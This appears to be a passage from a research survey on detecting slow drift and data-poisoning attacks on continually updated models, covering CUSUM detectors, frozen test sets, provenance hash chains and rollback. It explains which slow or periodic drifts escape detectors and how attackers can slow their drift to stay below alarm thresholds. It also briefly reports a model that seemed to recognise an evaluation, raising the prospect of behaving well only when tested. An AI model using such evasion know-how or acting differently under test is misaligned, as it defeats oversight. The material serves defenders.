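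Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, worked out the same limit for industrial systems in which an attacker falsifies every sensor. They compared CUSUM with a test that judges each reading separately. In a simulated chemical reactor, with both tests set to a false alarm rate of 2%, their bound on the lasting error was 1.28 times as large for the separate-reading test as for CUSUM. The attacker also needs to know more to evade CUSUM, because its running total depends on every reading since the last reset. But if the monitored system is unstable, even a small permitted error in the readings can grow without limit.

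Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, compared a test that accumulates deviations over time with one that does not, using a room-sized water treatment plant. They made an acid pump keep running while it reported that it was off. With both tests set to a 1% chance of false alarms, only the one that accumulated deviations detected the attack. They argue that researchers should assume attackers will evade the detector, and should measure how much damage an attacker can do without triggering an alarm.

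Other drift detectors compare a recent window of data with a reference window. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, 2024) proved which changes this comparison misses even with unlimited data. If both windows slide forward, it misses any pattern that repeats exactly once per window. If the reference window is fixed, it misses such a pattern only when the pattern also has the same average as the reference data. If the reference window keeps growing, it misses only changes confined to the initial reference period. Running several detectors together helps because a change must then escape all of them.

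A steady drift in one direction is not on this list, so it goes undetected only because real data are limited. Suppose the data drift by 0.01 standard deviations per step and the detector compares two neighbouring windows of ten observations. Their averages differ by 0.1 because of the drift, but chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.45. With 100 observations in each window, the drift produces a difference of 1.0 and chance only about 0.14. The attacker can respond by drifting ten times slower, which brings the difference back down to 0.1.

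### Slow sensor drift in simulated robots

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) measured how slow a drift must be to escape detection. Hong used four simulated walking robots, each with a model that predicted its next sensor readings. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a growing error to the velocity readings for up to 700 steps. Three families of detectors checked for unusual prediction errors. One tracked the errors' smoothed average, another tracked their variance, and the third counted how often they exceeded nearly all normal errors.

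For each robot and detector, the detector almost never raised an alarm when the drift rate was below a narrow range, and nearly always did when it was above that range. Within one detector family, this threshold varied about tenfold depending on the settings. Larger prediction models made fewer errors but hardly changed the threshold.

The threshold probably depends partly on how long the test ran. The detectors compared each run with a fixed baseline, so a drift too slow to detect in 700 steps might have triggered an alarm in a longer run.

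None of the detectors noticed an error that rose and fell in a regular wave. Hong attributes this to positive and negative errors cancelling out, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because the detectors used squared prediction errors, which can't cancel. The comparison was also uneven, because at the same nominal intensity a steady drift's final size was up to 700 times the wave's peak. Size isn't the full explanation either, since in one robot the most sensitive settings detected a steady drift that ended at about 0.2 but missed the largest wave, which reached 0.5. A wave is of limited use for a gradual drift attack because it keeps returning to its starting point.

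Moderate drift made Hopper, a one-legged robot, fall before any detector raised an alarm. At one intensity it fell after 25 steps on average, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Even with almost no drift, Hopper fell in about half of the runs.

These experiments tested injected sensor error, not poisoned training. The prediction models did not retrain on the false readings, so the attack could not shift the baseline. Hong also reports that CUSUM raised false alarms in over 95% of runs without drift, because the prediction error was not stable even in normal operation. A developer would need to check for this problem before using CUSUM on a language model.

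### Telling an attack from honest change

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether someone caused the change deliberately. Korycki and Krawczyk try to distinguish attacks from real drift by assuming that real drift becomes increasingly common in the data, while attacks come in bursts and make up a small part of it. Their detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and raises an alarm when the trend in its errors changes. It gives less weight to extreme examples and ignores inputs that look corrupted, so that poisoned data has less effect on what it learns.

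The new detector was tested on 12 data streams with two kinds of attack. The first gave false labels to 5% to 25% of the examples. The second inserted between 10 and 100 artificial patterns of 250 examples each, to imitate a real change. Under the first attack, classifiers using five existing detectors often fell close to random guessing as the share of false labels grew. The classifier using the new detector showed no sharp decline, even at 25%.

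Neither attack resembles a slow, sustained one, because random false labels push the model in no consistent direction and 250 examples are a short burst in streams of at least a million. If an attacker sent consistent data for months and slowly increased the amount, that data would match the detector's description of real drift.

Later studies also give little reason to treat a drift alarm as a sign of poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) checked whether alarms fell on poisoned samples in data from networked devices. When the poisoning used false labels, no alarm did. When it used added noise, one of 24 alarms did in one model, and one of two in another. This test may understate the connection, because an alarm that responds to accumulated damage could come later than the samples that caused the damage.

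According to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), the drift that attackers cause depends on the deployed classifier, because they probe it and then change their inputs to get past it. Most benign drift does not depend on the classifier, so this dependence is a more specific clue. For a language model, a change that affects one company or one kind of refusal, but not similar subjects, would be more suspicious than a general change in style. A news event could produce the same pattern, so a person would still have to look for the cause.

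A drift detector can make an attack harder even if it doesn't recognise the attack. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a system that sends the 500 most unusual files to a human analyst. They added a hidden pattern to harmless files in the training data so that malicious files with the same pattern would pass as harmless. Against the malware classifier alone, this worked in 87% to 100% of cases with the largest patterns. Against the classifier and some drift detectors together, adding more poisoned files could make the attack less successful. The detector had to learn to tell the poisoned files apart, which moved files with the pattern away from the centre of the harmless group and made them more likely to be sent to the analyst.

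### Comparing a language model with its original

A language model doesn't produce a single number that a developer can monitor for drift, so the developer has to create one with test questions. A frozen test set is a fixed list of questions about refusals, values and important facts that the developer gives to every version. It should be private, because an attacker who knows the questions can leave those answers alone and change others. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and fresh questions. If the developer has stored the original model, they can give it the fresh questions too, so the comparison doesn't depend only on questions chosen years earlier.

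*RADE* measures drift as the share of requests for which two consecutive versions give different kinds of response, such as answering instead of declining. This identifies which requests to inspect, but it misses changes in an answer's content. If 2% of requests change with every update, then after 20 updates the kind of response could differ from the original model's for up to 40% of requests, or for none if the same ones keep switching back and forth. Measuring the total change requires comparing the current version directly with the original.

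Comparing with the original also makes small changes easier to detect, because they add up. The model in the earlier example starts by refusing 94% of harmful requests and loses two percentage points with each update. With 240 test requests, chance alone typically produces a difference of about two points between versions, so the loss from a single update is hard to distinguish from chance. After five updates the model refuses 84%, and the ten-point difference from the original is about three and a half times what chance would typically produce.

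Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured chance variation directly by testing the same model twice, where the true difference is zero. Kaplan then trained copies on known amounts of harmful advice to see how small a shift the test could detect. The test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from variation in the model's answers rather than from the AI judge that scored them, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge.

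The harmful training made the models more self-interested and more willing to answer harmful requests. A single score over all the questions would have missed this, because only some kinds of behaviour changed. In an earlier run that covered seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change. Developers should therefore track each kind separately, with stricter thresholds because checking more scores would otherwise produce more false alarms.

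One of Kaplan's two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A developer who tested only the usual setting, with reasoning on, could therefore approve many small harmful updates without seeing a change. The drift could then reach users later if an operator shortened the reasoning to save money. Kaplan trained two small models on single datasets, so the experiment did not test a series of updates.

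Reading a model's activations might reveal such hidden drift. According to Kaplan, a monitor by Nghiem and colleagues separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, including on kinds of data it had not seen. It detected drift at about the same point in training as behaviour tests did, so it may not give earlier warning unless reasoning hides the change.

A tested model may appear to drift when the developer has only replaced the AI model that judges its answers. *Who Drifted* (2026) detects this by regularly giving the judge the same examples. If their scores change, the judge has changed. The paper also shows that checking repeatedly without correcting for it causes false alarms. A common test, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms in 67% and 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. A calibrated classical test controlled false alarms but missed a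 subtle change. The paper's own method limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often the developer checks.

A developer could also run CUSUM on the results of successive versions. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) does this with a measure of unequal treatment between groups, but only on simulated data. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the statistical case for such monitoring and lists user feedback and refusal policies among the things that can drift.

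The practices developers have published are more limited. The live tests that Meta and OpenAI have described compare a new version with the one already in use. Outsiders can't easily make longer comparisons, because companies often update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan also cites Anthropic's 2026 report that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every comparison with its original version.

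### Screening batches and recording their sources

A developer can also test a batch before using it by comparing a copy of the model trained with the batch to one trained without it. Nelson's work on spam filters included a defence of this kind, which rejected messages that made the filter noticeably worse. This check misses batches whose effect is too small to distinguish from chance. It also misses poison that takes effect only in combination with ordinary data, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

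Influence tests become more useful if the developer keeps the results and adds them up by source. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) for each supplier could then reveal data that keeps pushing the model in the same direction, as tracking each worker does in distributed training. This works only if the attacker keeps using the same accounts, and only for effects the developer thought to measure.

Adding up effects requires a record of which data went into which version. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes a chain of hashes, short codes computed from files, in which any change to a file changes its code. The code for version t is

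hₜ = Hash(Wₜ, hₜ₋₁, Hash(Bₜ))

where Wₜ stands for the model's weights and Bₜ for the batch that trained it. Each code depends on the previous one, so nobody can alter an old record without changing every later code. An outside auditor who holds the latest code can therefore check the whole history. Nagaraj designed the chain for companies that have a reason to hide updates, since reporting a large one could force them to stop using the model until someone has reviewed it.

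The chain shows that the records are intact, but not that a batch was legitimate or who supplied it. The developer has to store the source of each example separately and keep the batch itself. If privacy rules require deleting users' conversations, the code remains but nobody can examine the data behind it. Nagaraj also proves that any test with limited precision misses some changes to the weights, and therefore recommends occasional audits with full access to the model as well as continuous records.

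### What rollback restores

Rollback replaces the current model with a stored checkpoint. If the checkpoint is intact, this restores the old weights exactly, and it can be fast, as when OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day. After a slow attack, choosing the right checkpoint is hard. CUSUM usually dates the start of a change to the last time its running total was zero. In the earlier example that is step 25, but the drift started at the first step, so returning to step 25 would leave nearly half of the shift in place.

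The developer therefore needs checkpoints from well before the alarm. If each step in the example were one update, 57 updates would take about 12 days for a model that changes every five hours, and almost five years for one that changes monthly. A developer who can't store every version could keep the original, all the recent ones and a few from in between.

Going back that far also discards everything the model learned from legitimate data after the checkpoint. The restored model may lack information about recent events or handle new kinds of requests badly, and it may again have weaknesses that attackers know about and later updates had fixed. To recover what was lost, the developer has to train the model again on the data collected since the checkpoint. If that data still includes the poisoned examples, the drift returns. The developer needs good records of where the data came from to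 remove them. If nobody can identify the poisoned examples, the developer has to choose between discarding legitimate data and keeping some poisoned examples.

Repairing the current model instead of rolling it back keeps more of what it has learned. Seth and colleagues include several repair methods in their library. One subtracts a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and adds the difference to the drifted model's weights. This takes seconds and needs no training, but it requires stored reference models. It is also designed to restore lost refusals, so it may not remove a planted claim about a company. Another method, unlearning, trains the model to stop giving unwanted answers. Seth and colleagues warn that this may only suppress the answers, because other researchers have brought back hazardous behaviour with a little further fine-tuning.

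Updates would be easier to undo if they never changed the main weights. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) stores the change each document would make to a model and temporarily applies only the relevant changes when a question arrives. As the number of documents added to Llama-3.1-8B grew to 10,000, ordinary continued training first improved the model and then made it worse, while this method kept improving it. A developer could in principle delete one document's effect without losing the others. But the experiment did not include poisoned documents, and a poisoned entry would still affect answers to the questions it targeted until someone deleted it.

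Restoring the weights doesn't remove the attack's effects from the rest of the system. Models that predict users' ratings may have trained on the same false ratings, in which case they would push the restored model back toward the attacker's target. Agents may have stored notes that the drifted model wrote, which the restored model will read. The next training set may include conversations with the drifted model, and other developers may have trained on its output. The developer has to check each of these separately, and close the route the attacker used, before restarting the update loop.
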